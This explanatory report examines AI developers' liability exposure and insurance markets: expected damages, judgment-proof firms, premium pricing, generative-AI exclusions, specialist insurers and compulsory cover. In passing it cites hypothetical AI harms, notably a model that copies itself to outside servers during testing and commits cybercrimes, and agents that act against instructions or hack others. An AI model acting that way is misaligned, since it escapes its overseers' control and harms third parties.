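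Adding up the sums in plaintiffs' complaints would give far too high an estimate of liability, because plaintiffs may lose or be awarded less than they claim. If Wolf River had a 20% chance of winning and would then receive a tenth of its claim, the expected award would be $2.2 million. Defending the suit might cost another $1 million, even if the defendant won. The odds, the fraction awarded and the legal bill are all assumptions.

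The largest observed payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total would have been $375 million at the legal minimum of $750 per book and $75 billion at the maximum for willful copying, about 16 times Anthropic's revenue that year.

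The loss on each book was small, but one decision by the company caused all of the losses, and the authors sued together. A developer that sells the same model to all its customers faces this risk with other kinds of harm too, because a single flaw can injure many users at once. The average cost of past claims is a poor guide to what the developer would owe in a year when that happened.

Nobody has yet brought a catastrophic claim against an AI developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets the line between ordinary and catastrophic accidents at $100 million. Its examples include a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face break-in was a smaller accident of this kind. Product liability would probably not cover an accident during testing, because the developer has not sold the model to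 anyone, but negligence could.

Trout also distinguishes between accidents that harm customers and accidents that harm strangers. A developer whose product keeps hurting its customers loses sales, so it has a reason to fix the problem even if nobody sues. Strangers can't take their business elsewhere, so more of the developer's incentive to protect them has to come from liability.

### What a firm expects to pay

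For any single kind of accident, a developer's expected payment in a year is

*p* × min(*H*, *W*)

where *p* is the probability that the accident happens and a court holds the developer liable, *H* is the harm, and *W* is the developer's assets. The expression min(*H*, *W*) means whichever of the two is smaller. To cover several kinds of accident, one adds up the results, remembering that the developer can lose its assets only once.

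The table applies this to an accident that causes $20 billion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Both figures are assumptions, and in practice the chance would probably be lower for C than for A.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $130 billion | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Most it could pay | $20 billion | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Expected payment per year | $20 million | $1 million | $20,000 |
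| Share of revenue | 0.06% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss left to victims per year | None | $19 million | $19.98 million |

All three impose the same risk on the public, but A expects to pay 20 times as much for it as B and 1,000 times as much as C. Without insurance, liability therefore costs a poorly capitalized firm less, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a barrier to entry. If B could pay in full, it would expect to pay $19 million more a year, equal to 19% of its revenue.

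The firm also has less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of the accident, preventing $10 million of expected harm. The precaution is worth buying. Developer A would buy it, because it would save $10 million in expected damages. B would save only $500,000 and C only $10,000, so neither would buy it for financial reasons alone. This is the judgment-proof problem, and Trout reports strong evidence of it from studies of environmental liability, including one on oil and gas drilling.

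Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. The next table shows how much of the harm each developer could pay for.

| Harm | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 100% | 5% | 0.1% |
| $200 billion | 65% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| $1 trillion | 13% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Even A could pay for only part of a $200 billion disaster. But ordinary lawsuits give B nearly as much reason to be careful as A has, because B can afford to pay them.

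The formula leaves out expected future profits and lenders' claims. If investors value B at $5 billion because they expect future profits, its owners would lose $5 billion in a bankruptcy, not $1 billion. The accident would then cost them $5 million a year on average, still only a quarter of the $20 million in expected harm. Victims, however, may receive much less than *W*, because lenders with a claim on a company's property usually get their money first.

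The probability of an accident is the weakest part of the estimate. Buhl and colleagues' target is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. At an assumed $10 million per death, 1,000 deaths would cost $10 billion. If the developer just met the target, A's expected payment would be $1,000 a year. At the 0.1% assumed above, it would be $10 million. No dispute over legal doctrine could change the result by a factor of 10,000, so good evidence about the probability of an accident would improve the estimate most.

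In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil agrees that existing tort law poorly deters harms too large for anyone to pay for. He suggests adding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents. Developers would then pay in advance, on average, for the catastrophes they could never compensate.

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe through a similar failure. The developer could pay for only a small part of the catastrophe. Ignoring that part, the catastrophe's expected harm is $1 million a year. To charge the developer for that harm when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages, because the accident has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each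 year.

Developer A could pay that amount. Paying it would take everything Developer B owns, and Developer C could pay only about 2% of it, so the proposal works best on the firms that are already most able to pay damages. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and courts would need some idea of that to apply the proposal.

### Could developers pay $20 billion?

Trout tested whether frontier developers were judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is about the most that insurers could feasibly cover for a single company. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, though some companies hold several policies.

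Trout's December 2025 article used finances from the middle of that year. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Smaller companies such as Mistral, with annualized revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, with about $100 million, did not. Trout thought it very plausible that the bill would bankrupt such start-ups. Most of their assets were intangible, such as algorithms and staff expertise, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and their staff could leave.

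Three start-ups were harder to judge. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $2 billion, might have been able to raise the money if investors didn't panic. OpenAI probably lacked the cash but might also have found new investors. xAI was the least likely of the three to fail the test, despite its low revenue, because Elon Musk could support it and it had a huge supercomputer. Trout wasn't sure whether xAI owned or rented the supercomputer's chips, which he valued at about $4 billion.

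Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment, which Trout doubted a year earlier. Its October 2026 filing, as quoted by thezvi, shows $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The judgment would take about 15% of that $131.7 billion total.

Anthropic's spending commitments reduce this margin. Its cloud computing agreements alone total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. A harsher test subtracts the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year. That leaves about $62 billion, or $42 billion after the judgment, without counting new revenue or the money from the stock-market listing. Anthropic still passes, but under this test a judgment of a little over $60 billion would make it fail, rather than one of $130 billion.

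Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic would have to pay any uninsured losses from its own assets, and victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

Developer B, which has $1 billion, fails the test by a wide margin. It is more like the start-ups that worried Trout than like Anthropic today. A start-up that grew as fast as Anthropic might soon be able to pay, but a firm's riskiest years may come before then, when it has a capable model and little money.

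Trout doesn't think judgment-proofness is the industry's biggest problem, a conclusion that surprised him and goes against his earlier work. He gives more weight to the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is a guess about two unusual people with rich backers, so it is weaker evidence about a firm like B. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit if governments adopted his proposal for compulsory catastrophe cover. He says the company didn't fund the research, and its business gains little when he plays down the standard argument for compulsory cover.

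## Pricing the insurance a developer can buy

A developer can pay for any harm it causes from its own funds, or it can pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. An insured developer still pays the deductible, which is its agreed share of each claim, and anything above the policy's limit. The insurer covers the losses in between, so an estimate that adds the premium to the developer's whole expected liability counts those losses twice.

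### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer has to collect enough to pay the claims it expects, run its business and reward the investors whose money backs the policy in a bad year. Let *E* be the expected claims per year, *C* the capital the insurer holds against the policy, *k* the yearly return its investors want on that capital, *U* an extra charge for uncertainty, and *e* the insurer's expenses as a fraction of the premium. The premium is then

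(*E* + *kC* + *U*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose Developer B wants a limit of $50 million and has a 1% chance each year of a claim that uses up the whole limit. B pays smaller claims itself through its deductible. The expected claims are $500,000. If the insurer holds $5 million of capital and its investors want 10%, that adds another $500,000. The insurer charges $200,000 for uncertainty and spends 20% of the premium on staff, brokers and taxes. The premium comes to $1.5 million, only a third of which pays for expected claims. (All these inputs are assumptions.)

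The rate on line is the premium divided by the limit, which is 3% here. It allows a rough comparison between policies of different sizes. The next table gives the premium for the same $50 million limit at several assumed rates.

| Rate on line | Premium | Share of A's revenue | Share of B's revenue | Share of C's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | $1 million | 0.003% | 1% | 20% |
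| 3% | $1.5 million | 0.004% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 5% | $2.5 million | 0.007% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 10% | $5 million | 0.014% | 5% | 100% |

Trout uses a rate of 2% to 3%, which would put the premium at $1 million to $1.5 million. The rate is his assumed average for all US property and casualty insurance, including car and home insurance, not a price for AI cover. The worked example falls within his range only because of the inputs chosen for it.

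The capital charge is the part most likely to make AI cover expensive. An insurer can hold $5 million against a $50 million limit because it sells many policies and doesn't expect them all to pay out in the same year. If it had to set aside the full $50 million for B, the formula would give a premium of $7.1 million, or 14% of the limit.

A flaw in a widely used AI model could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a policy with a $1 million limit, and each company has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay no more than about $19 million in 99.5% of years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. To survive that year, the insurer needs $990 million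 beyond its expected claims, instead of $9 million. If that capital must earn a 10% return, holding it adds $99,000 a year to the cost of each policy, instead of $900.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer that covers both a frontier developer and its customers could face claims from all of them over the same flaw.

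The charge for uncertainty is also hard to set, because insurers have little claims history to work from. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published claims record for any of the specialist AI products it examined. An insurer that sells 100 one-year policies has a 37% chance of seeing no claims if the true chance of a claim is 1% per policy, and about a 5% chance if it is 3%. At 3%, the expected claims on B's policy would be $1.5 million, the entire premium in the example.

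The size of a claim is also hard to predict. CSIS notes that false or unlawful AI content has cost companies from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

### Published prices

Insurers rarely publish what they charge for AI liability cover. The prices that do appear are for ordinary business policies sold to small firms.

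An online calculator from Vouch, which insures start-ups, quotes $7,236 to $13,892 a year for directors-and-officers cover with a $1 million limit, or 0.7% to 1.4% of the limit. But the quote is for an example payments start-up with yearly revenue of $100,000 to $250,000, so it is a poor guide to what a firm that trains AI models would pay.

The broker RiskCube says on its marketing page that most early-stage AI start-ups pay $2,500 to $8,000 a year for combined technology errors-and-omissions and cyber cover, plus $1,500 to $4,000 for directors-and-officers cover. The total would be 0.08% to 0.24% of Developer C's revenue. RiskCube does not give the policy limits, so nobody can calculate a rate on line. As a seller, it also has reason to advertise low prices.

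Neither range should be scaled up in proportion to a $50 million limit. The first million dollars of cover is the most likely to pay out, so each additional million normally costs less. But a frontier developer is riskier than a payments start-up. Vouch's guide for AI companies says they should expect to pay more than other software firms with similar headcount, partly because of new kinds of claim and closer attention from regulators.

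Buyers may also be unwilling to pay for much investigation of their risks. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers. According to CSIS, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for a policy that explicitly covers generative AI. On an $8,000 policy, 10% is $800, enough for about half a day of red teaming at the rate assumed earlier.

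Developers A and B can get a usable price only from a quotation. A useful quotation lists the limit, the deductible, the models covered and the exclusions, because a cheap policy that excludes generative AI is worth little to a company that sells only generative AI.

### Four ordinary policies

A developer will usually have some ordinary business insurance before it buys special AI cover. How much of an AI loss that ordinary insurance pays for depends on the policy's wording, which insurers often wrote with other risks in mind.

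| Policy | What it might pay for | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's financial loss when the developer's software fails | Promises made in contracts; some product and regulatory claims |
| General liability | Accidental injury or property damage; defamation and some privacy claims | Purely financial losses; generative AI, if the insurer adds an exclusion |
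| Cyber | Data breaches, stolen records and the response to an attack | False answers and poor model performance |
| Directors and officers | Claims that executives misled investors or failed to supervise AI | Mistakes in the service the company sells |

Technology errors-and-omissions cover best fits a developer's everyday business. Insurers wrote it for software errors, and the law firm Fenwick notes that a policy could cover AI failures even if it doesn't mention AI. But Armilla, which sells AI liability cover, warns that many such policies exclude liability a firm has taken on by contract. If Developer B promises to cover copyright claims against its customers, it may have to pay for them itself.

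General liability insurance, which seems the natural fit for lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, may not pay for them. It covers accidents, and an insurer may argue that harm from an AI system the company chose to deploy was not an accident. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review also expects disputes over whether AI-written text counts as advertising, since these policies cover some harms only if they arise from advertising.

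Cyber insurance might cover B if someone hacked its systems, but perhaps not if B's own AI agent hacked someone else's. CSIS reports that a review of this year's AI break-ins, written with help from about 700 security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

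Directors-and-officers cover protects executives' personal wealth, so an exclusion in it could influence how they run the company. According to Eaglesham's article in the Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might sometimes deny this cover by citing a safety problem reported internally under the White House accord. He meant this as a way to enforce the accord, but it might also make executives less willing to have problems written down.

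A single incident can involve all four policies. Suppose B's agent leaks a customer's records, sends false accusations to that customer's clients and damages a machine. The leak looks like a cyber claim, the damaged machine like a general liability claim, and the customer's lost sales like an errors-and-omissions claim. If B's share price later falls, investors may also sue its directors. Each insurer could argue that another should pay, which is one reason to buy the policies from a single insurer or have the insurers agree in advance on who pays first.

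### The spread of exclusions

Insurers can avoid such disputes by excluding AI altogether. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. Its exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026.

The broadest of them, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal (2026). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage in separate cover for a company's products and completed work. A developer could lose its cover for both a musician's defamation suit and a suit over a death under CG 40 47, but only for the defamation suit under CG 40 48.

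Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Under that definition, a bank that uses a chatbot would lose part of its cover. A frontier developer would still be covered if a visitor slipped on its office floor, but it would lose cover for nearly everything it sells.

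Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley filed wording that excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to trigger the exclusion. The phrase "arising out of" is also broader than most business people expect, according to a second article in the National Law Review, because AI doesn't have to be the only cause of the loss. Other insurers cover AI, but only up to a sublimit below the policy's full limit. An estimate should count a $10 million policy with a $1 million AI sublimit as $1 million of AI cover.

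The most quoted figure for how far exclusions have spread is 2,369. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* traces it to Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state filings up to July 31, 2026. The search found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 of them already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed. Rosanes's account is probably more exact because it separates exclusions that were filed from those in force.

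On either reading, the number is a count of state records, not of insurers or policies. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers each filed one form in each of those 50 jurisdictions, they would create 3,000 records. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites.

An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG told Eaglesham that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and CSIS reports that the company has no current plans to apply the exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI, such as those for professional services or intellectual property.

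Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the new exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes an AI exclusion. Marsh represents companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover, but it also places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously. Studer accepts that autonomous agents create new risks that the industry still has to work out. Verisk is also considering exclusions for agents.

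### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 kinds of AI threat, such as false output, stolen data and agents that act against instructions, and compared each with 26 insurance items, for a total of 1,430 combinations. The items were 14 products or endorsements that cover AI, six ordinary kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions.

Three people independently coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade press, and used AI models to help find sources. When they couldn't settle a disagreement, they chose the more cautious code. But they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, because the contracts are mostly private.

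| Result | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% figure probably overstates how much the market covers. Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound, since a contract can exclude what the product page says is covered. They also coded Verisk's exclusions as applying to only three of the 55 threats, although a court might read the wording much more broadly. More than half of the 26 items are products designed to cover AI, so the result partly reflects which items were selected.

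Two products, from AIUC and the cyber insurer Coalition, account for 85 of the 243 covered combinations. None of these percentages measures how much a policy would pay. A policy that covers 44 threats up to $50 million may be worth less to a frontier developer than one that covers the developer's most likely threat up to $500 million.

CSIS reproduces a table showing less cover, which the Geneva Association adapted from Aon's work. It compares 14 categories of AI risk with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. This is compatible with Leung and colleagues' result because the table leaves out the specialist policies that supply most of the cover they found, and no single ordinary policy was meant to cover every category. Both results are poor guides to the share of a firm's losses that insurance would pay.

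Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers: those some insurers say they cover, those left to silent cover, those insurers exclude, and those unsuited to ordinary private insurance. The first tier includes false output, copyright infringement and model drift (a decline in accuracy as the world changes). The last includes intentional misrepresentation of a company's AI, because insurers don't normally pay for deliberate acts.

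The last tier also includes the failure of a model that many companies use. No product in the study covers the combined losses such a failure would cause across insurers' customers. This risk matters most to Developer A, whose models most companies use. B has few customers, so an insurer should find it easier to limit its losses from a flaw in B's model. In this respect, a new firm may be easier to insure than an incumbent.

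The insurance available doesn't closely match the incidents that occur. A companion study by Leung's group compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type. Public records may miss drift because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, insurers seem to prefer risks they can measure, and a model's accuracy is easy to test.

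### Specialist insurers

Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018, and its policy for AI errors has the $50 million limit mentioned earlier. A developer promises its customers a certain accuracy, and Munich Re insures that promise. This cover suits Developer C if it sells a tool with one measurable job, such as reading invoices. It suits Developer B less well, because a general-purpose model has no single error rate and the harm in a wrongful-death suit has little to do with average accuracy.

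AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also offers up to $50 million. It ties its cover for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs is a customer.

Armilla covers risks such as false output, mistakes by agents and damage to other people's property. It insures each customer for up to $25 million in total and $5 million per model. Developer A could therefore reach the full $25 million with five models, while B could insure its single model for only $5 million, a twentieth of B's yearly revenue.

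Testudo began selling AI cover in January 2026, mainly to medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Like AIUC and Armilla, it has links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Its chief executive told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business and the provider of its underlying model, so C's premium could depend partly on whose open model it adapts. Working this quickly keeps down the cost of a quotation, but an hour is too short to check whether C's changes have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

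Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's cyber extension covers poisoned training data, some infringement claims and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so B would qualify but a firm that only uses ChatGPT wouldn't.

A policy may cover less than its limit suggests. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could find that the version involved in an accident wasn't listed in the policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. That wording could exclude every frontier model, since nobody can yet fully explain how these models reach their answers.

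Some specialist policies also come from "surplus lines" insurers, which operate outside parts of the normal state insurance system. Leung and colleagues note that this affects the buyer's protection if the insurer fails.

Combining policies adds little cover for a large accident. If B could buy $50 million each from Munich Re and AIUC and $5 million from Armilla, it would have $105 million of cover. In the $20 billion accident from the earlier example, that would raise the share of the harm B could pay from 5% to about 5.5%. The cover would be more useful against a large but ordinary lawsuit, such as Wolf River's $110 million claim, if all three policies covered that kind of loss.

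### OpenAI, Anthropic and self-insurance

Even the best-known developers have found little cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through Aon. That is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 1.5% of the losses from a $20 billion accident. At Trout's average rate of 2% to 3%, this cover would cost $6 million to $9 million a year, but the price OpenAI pays isn't public and could be far from that range.

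OpenAI was also considering drawing on roughly $60 billion of investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help pay the copyright settlement.

These companies can afford more cover than insurers will sell them. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Eaglesham that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Testudo benefits if people believe cover is scarce, but Kalinich, whose employer earns money by arranging cover, also says the market has too little capacity for companies that build frontier models.

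Anthropic makes the same admission about catastrophes in its October 2026 stock-market filing. In passages quoted by the National Law Review, it also calls the market for AI cover "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to insure some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Among its main risks, it lists the possibility that its insurance and "contractual protections" may fall short, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. These warnings fit what insurers and brokers say about the market, although companies tend to list everything that could go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

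A $50 million policy would make little financial difference to Developer A, which earns that much in about 12 hours. If A had the same 1% chance of a full claim as in the worked example, it would pay a premium of $1.5 million a year to cover an expected loss of $500,000, so it would save $1 million a year on average by paying such losses itself.

A can also set up a captive, an insurer owned by the single company it insures. A pays premiums to the captive, and the captive pays A's claims and can buy further cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for cyber and similar risks since the 2010s. A captive can bring tax and regulatory advantages.

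Without reinsurance, however, a captive doesn't increase the money available to victims. If A moves $500 million of its own cash into a captive, its total resources are still $130 billion, so adding the captive's money to that total would overstate what A could pay.

A captive also costs money if its owner could have used the capital elsewhere. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%. If A borrowed $500 million at that rate to fund its captive, and the captive earned 4% on safe investments, the net cost would be $22.5 million a year. Using cash that A would have held anyway would cost far less.

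Developer B has no such spare cash. The $50 million needed for a captive is 5% of its assets and more than a month of its losses at the rate assumed earlier. With the same gap between borrowing costs and investment returns, the captive would cost $2.25 million a year before claims. An outside insurer in the worked example charges B $1 million more than expected claims, because the insurer can back many policies with the same capital. B therefore has more reason than A to buy insurance, if an insurer will sell it a policy.

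### Minimum premiums and underwriting tests

The insurer has to examine each customer, however small the policy. Suppose this costs $25,000, and the rest of the premium is 3% of the limit. A $50 million policy then costs $1,525,000, and the examination adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate on line. A $1 million policy costs $55,000, which is a rate of 5.5% and equal to 1.1% of C's revenue. An insurer could lower that rate by examining C less closely, but it would then know less about the risk.

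Insurers' tests also take up the developer's staff time. If B split its cover among three insurers, and each required one staff-month to answer questions and arrange access to the model, that time would cost B $75,000 at the assumed staff rate, in addition to the premium. B could avoid some of this cost by giving every insurer the same test results and audit report.

An audit is unlikely to pay for itself through a lower premium. Suppose B has one model audited for $700,000, the price estimated earlier, and the insurer halves its expected claims from $500,000 to $250,000 because of the result. If the other inputs stay the same, B's premium falls from $1.5 million to about $1.19 million. The saving of roughly $310,000 is less than half the price of the audit. The audit is easier to justify if it also leads the insurer to offer a higher limit, or if customers want to see it.

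### When customers demand cover

CSIS observes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Vouch says that growing AI companies add errors-and-omissions, cyber and directors-and-officers cover to meet the demands of large customers or investors. A new developer may therefore need insurance to make sales, even though no law requires it.

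Developer A can more easily refuse such demands. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at a year's fees, and other large developers offer similar terms. CSIS reports that even large companies accept these terms because they have so few frontier models to choose from. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to pay intellectual property claims against their customers, but not claims over deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks.

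A customer that chooses B over A may want better terms to compensate for the greater risk. Suppose B's first large customer offers a $2 million contract but demands $10 million of cover. At a 3% rate on line plus the $25,000 examination, the policy costs $325,000, or 16% of the contract. If the same policy satisfies all B's customers, it costs about 0.3% of B's $100 million revenue. The demand is therefore most expensive, relative to revenue, for a firm still looking for its first customers.

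C can treat the decision as an ordinary investment. If customers want $5 million of cover, the policy costs $175,000, or 3.5% of C's revenue. At a profit margin of 40% before the premium, C recovers that cost if the policy secures about $440,000 of sales that it would otherwise have lost. This is less than 9% of its present revenue, so a single medium-sized contract could justify the policy.

As with an audit, the wait can be a bigger problem than the price. If a customer won't sign until an insurer has spent six weeks testing B's model, and B's investors won't provide more money until the customer signs, the delay could endanger B.

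### Whether a policy earns trust

Sellers of AI insurance argue that it helps small firms grow. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, compares its standard with SOC 2, a security certification that start-ups use to reassure large customers, according to Fortune (2025). He points to the experience of Nat Friedman, an AIUC investor who once ran the software company GitHub, where customers were wary of the intellectual property risks of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, when it launched. Upstarts Media reports that Kvist also sees insurance as something that people who want faster AI progress and people who fear it can agree on.

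There are good reasons to think a policy would help, although the evidence so far comes mostly from people who sell or invest in such insurance. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can promise to cover copyright claims against its customers, and everyone will believe it has the money. If B makes the same promise, a customer may doubt that B will still exist when a claim arrives. With a policy, the customer can rely on an insurer that has more money than B.

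A policy may also be evidence that the product is safe, since the insurer has put its own money at risk. This evidence is stronger the more carefully the insurer chooses whom to cover. Suppose 80% of new AI firms are careful, and an insurer accepts 90% of the careful firms and 45% of the careless ones. A customer who sees a policy can be 89% confident that the firm is careful. If the insurer instead accepts 80% of the careless firms, the customer can be only 82% confident, barely more than the 80% without a policy.

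Cyber insurance gives some reason to expect that insurers will screen AI developers only weakly. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on making customers improve their security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. AI insurers that run their own tests or require an audit may do better, but they will face the same competitive pressure, because a start-up that needs cover quickly has reason to prefer the insurer with the lightest checks.

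A customer who relies on B's policy should also check who else relies on it, because the limit usually applies to all claims in a year combined. If B has a $10 million policy and one flaw harms 50 customers equally, each can expect only $200,000 from the insurer, even though all 50 may have asked for $10 million of cover before signing.

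## Deciding whether insurance should be compulsory

None of the frontier AI laws requires developers to buy liability insurance, but a law that did could make poorer firms pay for the full risk they create. In the earlier example, a $20 billion accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and Developer B expects to pay only $1 million of the $20 million in expected annual harm. If B had to insure against the full $20 billion, a premium covering only expected claims would be $20 million a year, a fifth of B's revenue.

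| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without insurance | $20 million | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Premium equal to expected claims | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Increase as a share of revenue | None | 19% | 400% |

The mandate would cost Developer A nothing on average, because A already expects to pay for the whole accident. Developer C's figure shows why the same rule couldn't cover every AI firm, although C's true chance of causing such an accident is probably far below 0.1%.

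Is B's extra $19 million a barrier to entry? Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its own practices. That seems right for the $20 million, which is harm B would otherwise impose on other people.

It is less convincing about what an insurer would charge. Suppose the insurer holds capital worth a tenth of the limit, as in the $50 million policy priced earlier. It needs $2 billion for $20 billion of cover, and a 10% return for investors adds $200 million a year to the premium. With expenses at 20% of the premium, B would pay $275 million, nearly three times its revenue, even without a charge for uncertainty. Only $20 million of that reflects expected harm. Anyone judging a mandate should ask how much of the premium covers expected harm and how much covers capital,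 because a premium made up mostly of capital costs could keep out a firm whose benefits exceed its risks.

### What the insurer has to notice

A mandate might also lead insurers to inspect developers. Unlike an auditor paid by the developer, an insurer that misjudges the risk has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to keep checking for as long as the policy runs. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

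But insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely the premium follows the developer's behavior.

Take the earlier precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. Without insurance, B saves $500,000 in expected damages by taking it. With full cover and a premium that tracks the risk exactly, B saves $10 million and takes it. If the premium ignores the precaution, B saves nothing, and the mandate has made it slightly less careful than before. Let *q* be the fraction of the fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on through a lower premium. The precaution pays for B if

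*q* × $10 million > $5 million

so the insurer has to recognize more than half of the improvement. An insurer that can't measure the improvement could still refuse to cover B without the precaution, provided it knows which precautions work.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two ways to write such a law.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and firms that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
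| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for threats such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with high financial ratings; no captive owned by a single developer |

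He expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would compete for a new market, make a rough guess at the price and wait for claims to come in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own and which have little reason to challenge them.

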